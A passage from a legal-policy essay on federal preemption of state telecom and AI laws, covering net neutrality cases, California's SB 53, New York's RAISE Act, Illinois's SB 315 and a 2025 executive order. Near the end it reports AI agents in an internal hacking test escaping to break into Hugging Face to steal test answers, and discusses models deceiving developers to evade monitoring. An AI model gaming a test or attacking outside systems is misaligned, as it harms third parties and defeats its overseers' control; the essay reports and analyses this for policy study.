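In *Brand X* (2005), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a cable company "offers" its customers a connection plus some processing that makes it work, or a single product that combines the two, as the FCC said. The processing included domain name system lookups, which turn the website address a customer types into the numerical address of a server. Cable companies also stored copies of popular pages nearby so that they loaded faster. The Court found the statute ambiguous and the FCC's reading reasonable. Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared the cable company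 to a pizzeria that delivers pizzas but claims not to offer delivery.

The classification became a major political dispute because of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. A provider controls the last stretch of cable to the customer, so it can slow or block a competitor's product. In 2005 the FCC fined a small telephone company, Madison River, for blocking internet telephone services that competed with its own. But in 2010 and 2014 the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, ruled that the FCC could not impose net neutrality on an information service. The FCC responded in 2015 by reclassifying broadband and banning blocking, slowing and paid priority.

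Under a new administration, the FCC repealed the bans in 2018 but still required providers to disclose the practices it had banned. A provider could slow down a competitor's videos as long as it told people. The FCC argued that publicity, antitrust law and consumer protection law would deter most abuses at lower cost.

The FCC also tried to stop states from bringing the bans back. Its "Preemption Directive" barred states from imposing any rule that the FCC had "repealed or decided to refrain from imposing", or any rule stricter than the new federal policy.

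### Mozilla and the limits of an agency's policy

In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld the new classification but struck down the Preemption Directive (edited opinion reprinted in Benjamin and Speta, *Internet and Telecommunication Regulation*, 2020). The judges reasoned that an agency with no authority to regulate a subject has no authority to stop states from regulating it. When the FCC moved broadband out of Title II, it gave up its power to impose common-carrier duties, and Congress had not given it a separate power to block state laws.

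The FCC offered several sources for such a power. One was the geographic argument from the Vonage case, but the judges replied that this argument only marks the boundary between federal and state jurisdiction, and the agency still needs authority to regulate on its own side. (In Vonage's case the FCC had not given up that authority, because it had never placed internet telephony in the light category.) Another was a statute declaring it national policy to keep the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". The court answered that a statement of policy doesn't delegate power to anyone.

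When the FCC forbears from (declines to apply) a Title II duty, the statute bars states from enforcing that duty too. The FCC argued that it would be odd if it could block state rules for a heavily regulated service but not for a lightly regulated one. The judges disagreed, because Congress had given the agency wide powers over heavily regulated services and hardly any over lightly regulated ones. The FCC could have kept broadband in Title II, forborne from most of the duties and kept states from reimposing them, but it could not "completely disavow Title II" and still rely on forbearance.

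Judge Williams dissented from this part of the ruling. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, he said the majority had in effect told the FCC that it may free the internet from Title II but "can't give its decision any effect in the real world". He expected the strictest state's rules to prevail everywhere. That is a reasonable worry about a national network, but he overstated it, because the FCC's decision still removed the federal duties, and nothing replaced them in states that passed no law of their own.

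### California and New York fill the gap

California passed a net neutrality law in September 2018, soon after the *Lange* decision. Next TV's *Court Boosts FCC Case in State Net Neutrality Fight* had called that decision "a big boost" for the FCC in its dispute with the states. California's law bars providers from blocking or degrading lawful traffic or selling priority, and it covers service to customers in California, wherever the provider is based. Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Approves California's Net Neutrality Law, Shifts Focus to FCC* (2022) describes the law as essentially a state version of the FCC's 2015 rules.

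Industry associations sued, arguing that even without the Preemption Directive, California's law conflicted with the policy behind the FCC's decision. In January 2022 the Ninth Circuit ruled for California. Judge Schroeder wrote in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) that only an exercise of federal regulatory authority can displace state authority, so it hardly mattered whether the state's law conflicted with the FCC's goals. The court also found no conflict with the Communications Act, which limits what the FCC may do with information services but does not impose the same limits on states. The Congressional Research Service's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) notes that the ruling also binds federal courts in Washington and Oregon, which have their own net neutrality laws.

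New York went further than the FCC had. In 2021 it required internet providers to offer low-income households a basic plan for at most $15 a month or a faster one for at most $20. The state could exempt providers with 20,000 or fewer households if the requirement would cause them unreasonable financial harm. A trial judge blocked the law, but the Second Circuit revived it in April 2024.

The providers argued that Congress had reserved the pricing of all interstate communications to the federal government. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *New York State Telecommunications Association, Inc. v. James* (2024), largely because of the history of cable television. When cable was a lightly regulated Title I service, as broadband is now, New York, Nevada and other states controlled its prices. In 1970 the Supreme Court affirmed a decision upholding Nevada's law. Congress expressly restricted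 state control of cable prices in 1984, which would have been unnecessary if federal law had already done so.

An older Second Circuit decision had held that federal law alone governs the prices of interstate telephone and telegraph service. The judges found that it did not apply because those companies were common carriers under detailed federal regulation. Companies in the more heavily regulated category therefore had more protection from state law than those in the lightly regulated one.

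The court had little sympathy for the providers, who were asking it to save them from the consequences of "their own strategic decisions". Several of the associations in the case had lobbied the FCC for the light category when Supreme Court precedent already tied an agency's power to preempt to its power to regulate. The court suggested they could go to New York's legislature, to Congress, or back to the FCC for a different classification.

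### The 2025 ruling that closed off the heavy category

One day before the Second Circuit ruled, the FCC had voted for a 2024 order that returned broadband to Title II and restored the net neutrality rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Second Circuit Preemption Decision Likely Won't Save New York Broadband Rate Regulation* argued that the order would doom New York's price cap, since the FCC would again have the power to rule out price regulation and bind the states. But in a paragraph it added after the vote, the FCC took no position on existing state programs.

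The providers challenged the 2024 order rather than accepting it and asking the FCC to use it against New York. The Sixth Circuit paused the order in August 2024 and struck it down on January 2, 2025, in *In re MCP No. 185*. It held that broadband providers "offer only an 'information service'" (quoted in Free State Foundation, *Court Sets Aside FCC's New Title II Order*, 2025). Earlier courts had deferred to the FCC's choice of category, but after *Loper Bright* the Sixth Circuit did not have to.

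The ruling leaves the FCC without a general direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reported that state net neutrality laws stayed in effect. The providers won protection from heavy regulation by a future FCC, but they also lost the easiest way around New York's price cap, because an FCC that cannot classify broadband under Title II cannot use forbearance to bind the states.

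The providers had meanwhile asked the Supreme Court to review the New York decision, and they pressed the request in October 2024 in *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (Lamken, Angstreich and colleagues, 2024). The Court declined in December, and the price cap took effect in January 2025. AT&T responded by ending sales of its wireless home internet service in New York, which it could do while keeping its mobile phone customers there. In August 2025 the advocacy groups that had defended the federal rules announced that they would not take the Sixth Circuit's decision to the Supreme Court.

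### Why *Lange* and *Mozilla* point in different directions

Under *Lange*, the lightly regulated category protects a service from state law, while under *Mozilla* it is a reason the FCC cannot provide that protection. The two decisions are technically compatible. In *Lange*, a company challenged one state's regulation of one service and argued that it conflicted with federal policy. In *Mozilla*, the FCC had tried to cancel a whole class of state laws in advance, and the D.C. Circuit left open whether a particular state law might conflict with the 2018 order.

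The courts disagree more fundamentally about where the power to displace state law comes from. The Eighth Circuit asked only whether Minnesota's rules conflicted with a federal policy, while the D.C. Circuit asked who had authorized such a policy to bind the states. The providers in New York tried to reconcile the cases by arguing that *Mozilla* covered only express preemption, so a conflict with the FCC's policy could still preempt the price cap. The Second Circuit replied that if Congress gave the agency no power to preempt expressly, the agency could not have that power by implication.

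Three weeks after *Mozilla*, the Supreme Court declined to review *Lange*. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, agreed with that decision but doubted the Eighth Circuit's theory (*Lipschultz v. Charter Advanced Services*, 2019). The Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal "Law", and he questioned whether a policy, "let alone a policy of nonregulation", counts. If it did, he reasoned, the executive branch could make law by declining to act.

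Cooper, in *FCC's "Final Agency Action" to Restore Internet Freedom*, argues that the 2018 order is different because the FCC formally adopted it. That answers part of Thomas's objection, since Charter could point only to a general policy and an undecided question. But Thomas would also require the policy to appear in the statute's text or follow necessarily from it, and formally adopting an order can't give the FCC a power that Congress withheld.

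The Sixth Circuit's ruling gives providers a somewhat better argument than they had in 2019. If the statute makes broadband an information service, they can say that Congress, rather than the FCC, chose light regulation. But the court in *ACA Connects* already rejected a version of this argument, because a limit on a federal agency's authority doesn't bind the states.

*Lange* is still binding in the Eighth Circuit. Minnesota cannot regulate internet telephony that counts as an information service, while California applies its net neutrality law, and New York a price cap, to broadband in the same category. Most of the recent reasoning favors the states, and I do not expect another appeals court to extend *Lange* to a new industry.

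### When a light category protects a company from state law

A company that wins a light federal category escapes the federal duties of the heavy one. It escapes state duties as well only if Congress has barred them, or has authorized an agency to bar them and the agency has done so. Communications law contains most of the possible combinations:

| Federal treatment | Can states add duties? |
|---|---|
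| Telecommunications service under full Title II duties | Yes, unless they conflict with federal law or the FCC's decisions |
| Telecommunications service with some duties removed by forbearance | They cannot reimpose the duties the FCC removed |
| Information service | Yes under the Second and Ninth Circuits' broadband rulings; no under the Eighth Circuit's telephone ruling |
| Cable television prices since 1984 | Only as far as Congress allows |

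Some invented numbers show how this changes a company's choice. Suppose the heavy category costs a provider $12 million a year and blocks state rules, while the light category costs $2 million and allows them. If each state that passes its own rules adds $1 million, the light category is cheaper until ten states have done so. If the federal agency used forbearance to cut the heavy category's cost to $6 million, the break-even point would fall to four states.

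Only a minority of states passed net neutrality laws after 2018, so the providers may still have benefited overall. If they made a mistake, it was expecting the lighter regulatory category to settle the question nationwide.

Congress could have settled the question by statute. In 1998 it barred states from taxing internet access, without creating a federal tax instead, and it later made the ban permanent. But such bans are unusual. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviewed how Congress had handled earlier technologies and found that it typically displaced state law only when it also set a federal rule.

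An AI developer could make the same mistake as the providers by persuading a federal agency to declare that advanced models need no federal license or testing. Under the reasoning in *Mozilla*, a state's 15-day accident-reporting rule would still apply after that declaration. The FCC would face the same objection if it tried to override state AI laws without a statute authorizing it to do so.

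## State AI safety laws and the definitions that decide who must comply

The 15-day accident-reporting rule in the earlier examples comes from California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of its definitions. All three laws apply to developers that train models using more than a stated amount of computation, and they impose the heaviest duties only on those with high revenue. A developer can therefore try to change its business just enough to fall outside a definition, as companies in other industries have tried to do.

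### What the three laws require

California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower, with "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency". New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The amendments replaced a computing threshold with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor of Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, on July 6, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

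The table follows the enacted texts of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the amended RAISE Act from the New York State Senate, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
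| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million last year, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, "in detail" | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who manage the risk of serious incidents | None | Employees who manage the risk of serious incidents |
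| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, plus a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general, plus the state emergency agency |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, for most duties |

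A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what protections it then applies, and how it keeps outsiders from stealing the model. The states let each developer choose its own danger thresholds, but a developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its published framework.

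All three laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

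The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

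New York's deadline for reporting an incident is stricter than California's because it is shorter and can start earlier. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a developer that investigates for two months could argue that it discovered nothing until the investigation ended. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. All three states give 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

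The California and Illinois whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job includes managing the risk of these incidents. California legislators removed contractors late in the drafting, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that critics objected to the narrower eligibility. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates, in nearly the same words as the Illinois law, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the channel as an Illinois improvement. Illinois mainly adds an audit. The auditor can have no financial stake in the developer and must see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within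 30 days.

### Colorado regulates decisions about people

Colorado's law covers AI systems based on their use, regardless of how much computation went into training them. The state passed a broad AI statute in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people, such as whether to hire someone. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

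DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that Colorado's new AI law drops the old one's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law relies mainly on notice, documentation and consumer rights. If a tool contributes to a decision against someone, the organization using it must describe the tool's role within 30 days, according to CFO Dive.

The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), defines the technology as anything that processes personal data and computes an output such as a score, ranking or recommendation. A small program that ranks job applicants can therefore fall under the Colorado law and none of the other three, while a frontier model that only designs proteins can fall under the other three but not Colorado's. A company could not avoid the Colorado law by training a smaller model, but it could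 have a manager make each decision and then argue that the tool's score had no material influence.

### Counting the computation

The 10^26 threshold counts the arithmetic that computers perform in training. A model trains on text cut into tokens, pieces about three-quarters of a word long. To process one token, it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers it consists of. That makes 2 operations per parameter. Training then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more. For N parameters and D tokens, the total is about

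C = 6 × N × D.

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25 operations, which is 1% below the threshold of 10^26. One trillion more tokens would raise the total to 1.02 × 10^26. The formula omits some operations, and its error can exceed 1%, so a developer this close to the threshold would have to measure the computation it actually used.

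Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion per token would need about 2 × 10^25 operations to train on the same 33 trillion tokens. That is a fifth of the threshold, even though the model is four times the size of the first one.

All three laws also count later training, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training rewards the good ones. Generating the attempts can take most of the computation in reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer has used 9.9 × 10^25 operations, then uses 3 × 10^24 more to generate attempts and 5 × 10^23 to adjust the model. If both count, the total is 1.025 × 10^26 and the laws apply. If only the adjustments count, the total is 9.95 × 10^25 and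 they don't. The phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning probably covers both, but a developer in this position would have reason to argue otherwise.

These invented developers are all close to one of the lines:

| Developer | Training computation | Revenue last year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9.9 × 10^25 | $2 billion | Outside all three laws |
| Birch | 9.9 × 10^25, then 2 × 10^24 of fine-tuning | $2 billion | Large frontier developer |
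| Cedar | 1.02 × 10^26 | $499 million | Frontier developer |
| Dogwood | 1.02 × 10^26 | $501 million | Large frontier developer |
| Elm | 1.02 × 10^26 | $20 million, but its parent company had $3 billion | Large frontier developer |

Cedar must publish a short report with each new model, including its release date and intended uses. It must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Dogwood must provide a safety framework, summaries of its risk assessments and regular reports on models it uses internally.

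Cedar also benefits because each state's civil penalty for breaking these rules applies only to large frontier developers. Cedar is legally required to report an accident, but the statute sets no fine if it doesn't, so an attorney general would need to find another law to use.

A revenue test also lags behind developers' growth in a fast-growing industry. A developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and earns $4 billion in 2027 does not count as large until January 2028. Regardless of what it builds, a laboratory that raises billions from investors but sells nothing may never count as large.

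### Staying small or splitting up

The table shows how each way out fares against the three texts. Where a clause is unclear, no court has yet interpreted it.

| Way out | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay below 10^26 operations | Open | Open | Open |
| Divide revenue among affiliates | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Divide training among affiliates | Possibly open | Closed | Closed |
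| Fine-tune another firm's model | Open | Open | Probably open |
| Distill another firm's model | Open | Open | Open |
| Train in another state | Probably closed | Closed | Probably closed |
| Stop serving the state | Unclear | Open, at a high cost | Unclear |
| Keep the model for internal use | Avoids the public report | Avoids the public report | Avoids the public report |

Alder avoids coverage by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. Legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

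In California and New York, a developer that starts a training run intending to exceed the compute threshold counts as a frontier developer, and must comply, from the start of the run. But developers count their own training compute, and neither law assigns a state office to check the total. Illinois's auditors won't catch an undercount either, because a company hires an auditor only after it has accepted that it is a large frontier developer.

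The threshold also applies to each model separately. A company that has trained a frontier model can release a smaller one without the public report required for frontier models, and California encourages but does not require it to report accidents involving the smaller model.

A developer cannot lower the revenue that counts under the three laws by dividing it among affiliates, because all three add up the revenue of every company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares its owner. None defines control in its text, so it is unclear whether the revenue of a big investor with a minority stake and several board seats would count.

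Dividing the training may work better in California. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and a sister company trains it further with another 6 × 10^25, which puts the finished model over the threshold. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has itself used that much computing power, and its rule on affiliates covers only revenue. New York and Illinois define "person" to include a group acting in concert, which would cover the two subsidiaries together. SB 53 has no such definition. California could still argue that the parent company trained the model through its subsidiaries, and courts must read the statute liberally, so the scheme could fail. It would also do little for a developer that still has to comply in New York.

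### Building on another company's model

A company can get a powerful model without paying to train one, because some developers publish model weights that anyone can download and fine-tune. Suppose a company takes a model that someone else trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The result is a frontier model, but the company is not a frontier developer under the California and New York definitions, because it supplied only 1% of the 10^26 threshold itself.

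Illinois instead defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold. The more natural reading is that a fine-tuner must use that much computing power itself, as in the other two states, but Illinois could argue that the earlier training counts toward the fine-tuner's total.

This exemption spares thousands of businesses that adapt models for ordinary purposes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies which only use, host or build applications on other firms' models fall outside the New York law. But fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, and the company that removes them has none of the safety duties.

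The original developer of a model may keep some responsibility after someone else modifies it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Governor Hochul's signing memo, which says that a developer may describe the limits of its knowledge when it reports an incident with a model that an unaffiliated party has modified. This implies that the original developer might file such a report, but the memo doesn't say when it must. A developer that has published a model's weights may never learn how others have changed or used them.

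Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger model's outputs, is a larger gap. The smaller model gains similar abilities with much less computation. If its training takes 5 × 10^24 operations, it is at 5% of the threshold, however many the larger model took. The first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to JD Supra. New York dropped that clause when it aligned the law with California's, and neither SB 53 nor SB 315 has one. Large developers can also distill their own frontier models and release the smaller ones without a risk report.

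New York's old clause matched the danger better because it took account of where a model's abilities came from. But it would have been harder to enforce, because a state can't easily prove which model produced another company's training data.

### Moving, leaving and keeping models internal

Training a model in another state does very little to avoid these laws. The RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so it applies to a model trained in Texas as soon as New Yorkers can use it. SB 53 has no location clause and applies to anyone who has trained a large enough model, although a California court would probably require some link to the state, such as customers or an office. Most of SB 315 doesn't mention location either.

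A developer could leave New York's market instead. It would have to stop developing the model, running it and selling access to it there, and block users in the state. A developer that has published its weights cannot really leave, because anyone in New York can run a copy, and the model is then "operating" in the state. Leaving California is harder still for a company with headquarters there, like OpenAI or Anthropic, because turning away Californian customers would not remove the company from the state. The three states together have about a fifth of the American population. Leaving them to avoid producing some documents and a $1 million fine would make sense only for a company with very few customers there.

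A developer can delay the public report by keeping a model inside the company. The report is due when the developer "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving an outside evaluator access doesn't count. A company could therefore use its strongest model for years, to write code or do research, without telling the public that it exists.

In California and New York, a large developer's framework must explain how it manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer choose that schedule, but New York's office has to agree to it. The summaries are confidential. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the assessments public, according to a California Legislature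 analysis.

A developer can also reduce its duties without leaving any category, by rewriting its framework. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but none of the three laws requires anyone to approve the change. A company can therefore raise an inconvenient safety threshold before explaining why. Developers also have an incentive to make the first draft vague, since a vague promise is harder to break. New York calls for a framework "in detail", and Illinois will have auditors, who can report that a framework is unclear but cannot make the developer adopt a stricter one.

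Unlike the other two laws, SB 53 makes an exception where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. If a defense contract barred a developer from telling outsiders about a certain model, the developer could withhold an incident report that would reveal it. The word "strictly" should prevent vague claims of conflict, but the developer helps negotiate the contract, so it has some say in which state duties the exception removes.

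### Letting a federal report count as a state report

SB 53's equivalence clause lets a developer meet California's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard. The Office of Emergency Services must first adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. That standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. Once the developer declares to the office that it will comply this way, failing to meet the federal standard violates California law.

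A voluntary federal standard can become binding through California law. Federal guidance documents normally carry no penalty, but if California designates one and a large developer opts in, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer fails to follow it.

The weak point is the term "substantially equivalent". A federal 72-hour deadline would easily qualify. If the federal deadline were 30 days, the office would have to decide whether twice California's limit is close enough, and a state government that wanted to please developers might say yes. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard later becomes too weak. But the federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state could end up depending on a federal agency to learn about an accident in San Francisco.

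New York copied the clause and fixed that last problem by requiring developers to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. Illinois goes further and lets developers satisfy its whole Act by meeting a designated federal standard, but only if that standard also requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own.

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still a bill, OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had made comparable federal or European commitments, such as signing a safety agreement with a federal agency or the European Union's code of practice. This rule would have spared companies from documenting the same tests several times. It would also have let developers choose which government's commitments to follow, including voluntary agreements whose terms are whatever the two sides will accept.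 The clause California enacted is much narrower. It accepts only federal standards, covers only incident reports and lets the state choose the standard.

Without a general federal AI safety statute for the states to designate, the clause matters for now mainly as a model for later laws.

### What developers have done so far

Only California has a record to examine, because the New York and Illinois laws start in 2027. That record is limited, since incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests and nobody outside the government can tell how many developers have filed. California's first anonymized report on incidents is due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029.

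Publishing a framework is weak evidence that SB 53 changed a developer's behavior. California's legislature found that the major developers had adopted frameworks voluntarily before the law passed, though it thought some of their reporting was inconsistent. But since January 2026, a large developer can face a penalty for ignoring its own framework.

The first well-known accusation of this kind came within weeks. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), a blog post, argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk level in OpenAI's framework and that the company had released it without following the framework's apparent requirements. OpenAI interpreted the wording differently. The allegation comes from a minor source, and no court or regulator is known to have endorsed it. The dispute still shows why it matters who interprets a framework, since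 the company that wrote the ambiguous sentence also benefits from the ambiguity.

A more serious test came on July 16, 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to a commentary by Arnold and Llerena, first published by Lawfare, OpenAI revealed five days later that agents running on two of its models, one of them unreleased, had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. The agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack.

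OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold". Loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured, and nobody was. The damage was also far below the $1 billion threshold. The state's best argument would have relied on the category for deceptive models, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than provoke deception. But the state would still have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

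Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, says Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Whatever the merits of SB 1047, SB 53's definition of an incident is clearly too narrow for a law meant to give early warning. Such a law should ensure that the state learns when agents escape a test and attack another company, and it is lucky that this attack injured no one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also concludes that California needs to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

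OpenAI then asked for a stricter law, saying in August 2026 that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). It proposed that developers monitor models in training or testing for attempts to bypass security controls and leak other organizations' confidential information, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development, according to Kim (2026) in the South Korean outlet iNews24. A year earlier, OpenAI's head of global affairs had warned Newsom against rules that could drive startups out of California. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had opposed SB 53.

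OpenAI's change of position is documented, but not the reason for it. The attack may have changed minds inside the company. OpenAI may also have expected tougher rules anyway and preferred to help write them, or wanted its competitors to bear costs it was already paying. Kim reports that OpenAI has proposed letting states adopt core safety standards first and building a national standard from them, which would give it another reason to care what California's law contains.

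Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also said it had paused some internal work on a later model, Astra, after the model reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks. Safety frameworks are supposed to lead to such pauses, but OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing breach and had many other reasons to pause, so it is hard to attribute the decision to SB 53.

No public enforcement action under SB 53 is known. That could mean that developers are complying, that the attorney general is still investigating, or that the definitions leave little to enforce.

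There is no documented case of a frontier developer moving to escape a state AI safety law. Many technology companies warned that Colorado's 2024 law would make firms avoid the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, but Colorado replaced the law before it took effect, so nobody could test the prediction. The definitions also give a large developer little reason to relocate. Moving thousands of employees would cost far more than producing the documents SB 53 requires, and the developer would still have to produce most of those documents if it kept its Californian customers.

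## Federal pressure on state AI laws without an act of Congress

A developer gains little by relocating to avoid a state AI law, but a lot if a court blocks the law or the legislature never passes it. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, President Trump told several federal agencies to work toward those results. A year later, the Justice Department had joined one lawsuit against a state AI law and supported another, and the Federal Trade Commission had proposed a theory of preemption. The government had won no known ruling that a state AI law is invalid, but several state legislatures had become more cautious.

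### What the order told each agency to do

The order, printed as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), declares a policy of sustaining American AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Most of it consists of assignments:

| Task | Due | Known result by early December 2026 | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws | January 10, 2026 | Created in January; the department joined a case in Colorado and supported one in Minnesota | The attorney general's general power to litigate |
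| Commerce Department: list "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | No published list known | A statute on telecommunications policy; the list itself binds nobody |
| Commerce Department: deny some broadband money to listed states | March 11 | No state known to have lost money | The 2021 broadband statute, though its reach is disputed |
| All agencies: consider similar conditions on other grants | None | No grant known to have been withheld | Depends on each grant program |
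| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a national AI disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce's list | No standard known | No clear authority over AI models |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when consumer law preempts state AI laws | March 11 | Proposal issued July 1 | Its power over deceptive business practices |
| White House advisers: propose legislation | None | Proposals published in March | The president may recommend laws to Congress |

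The Task Force can sue without a new statute. Trump told it to challenge state laws "inconsistent with" his policy, but it can win only by showing that a state has violated the Constitution or a federal law.

The rest of the plan was supposed to depend on Commerce's list of state laws. The broadband penalty applies to states with laws on the list, and the FCC's deadline starts when Commerce publishes it. At a minimum, Commerce had to identify laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The first description fits the administration's complaint about Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the second could cover the safety frameworks and incident reports that California, New York and Illinois require.

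The order's exemption for child safety is narrower than often described. It only bars the White House's proposals to Congress from preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most data center matters or a state's own use of AI. The order does not stop the Task Force from suing over a child-safety law or Commerce from listing one.

The Justice Department has since taken on a broader role in AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes a group announced in November that coordinates criminal and civil enforcement and links the department to a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force. The group pursues people who misuse AI rather than suing states, and it gives the department no new grounds to challenge state laws.

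### The threat to broadband money

Congress provided about $42 billion in 2021 for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays to connect homes that lack fast internet. In 2025 the administration changed the rules to favor cheaper connections, leaving roughly half the money unspent on construction. Trump's order makes states with listed AI laws ineligible for this leftover money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

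Congress can attach conditions to grants, but under Supreme Court precedent the conditions must be clear, relate to the program's purpose, and leave states a real choice. An agency can add conditions only as far as Congress allows. The government's best argument is that the broadband statute lets the Commerce Department approve other uses of the money that serve the program's goals, which implies some discretion over the remaining funds. States can reply that they joined the program years before anyone mentioned AI laws.

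Trump told the Commerce Department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband construction and the AI applications that depend on broadband. The explanation is probably meant to satisfy the requirement that a condition on federal funding relate to the program being funded. The connection is weak for safety laws, since a developer's report on biological weapons risks has no obvious effect on whether rural homes get broadband.

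For other grants, agencies may consider letting a state keep its AI law if the state signs a binding promise not to enforce it while the grant lasts. Developers in that state would then get a temporary moratorium without an act of Congress.

### The FTC's theory that state law can require deception

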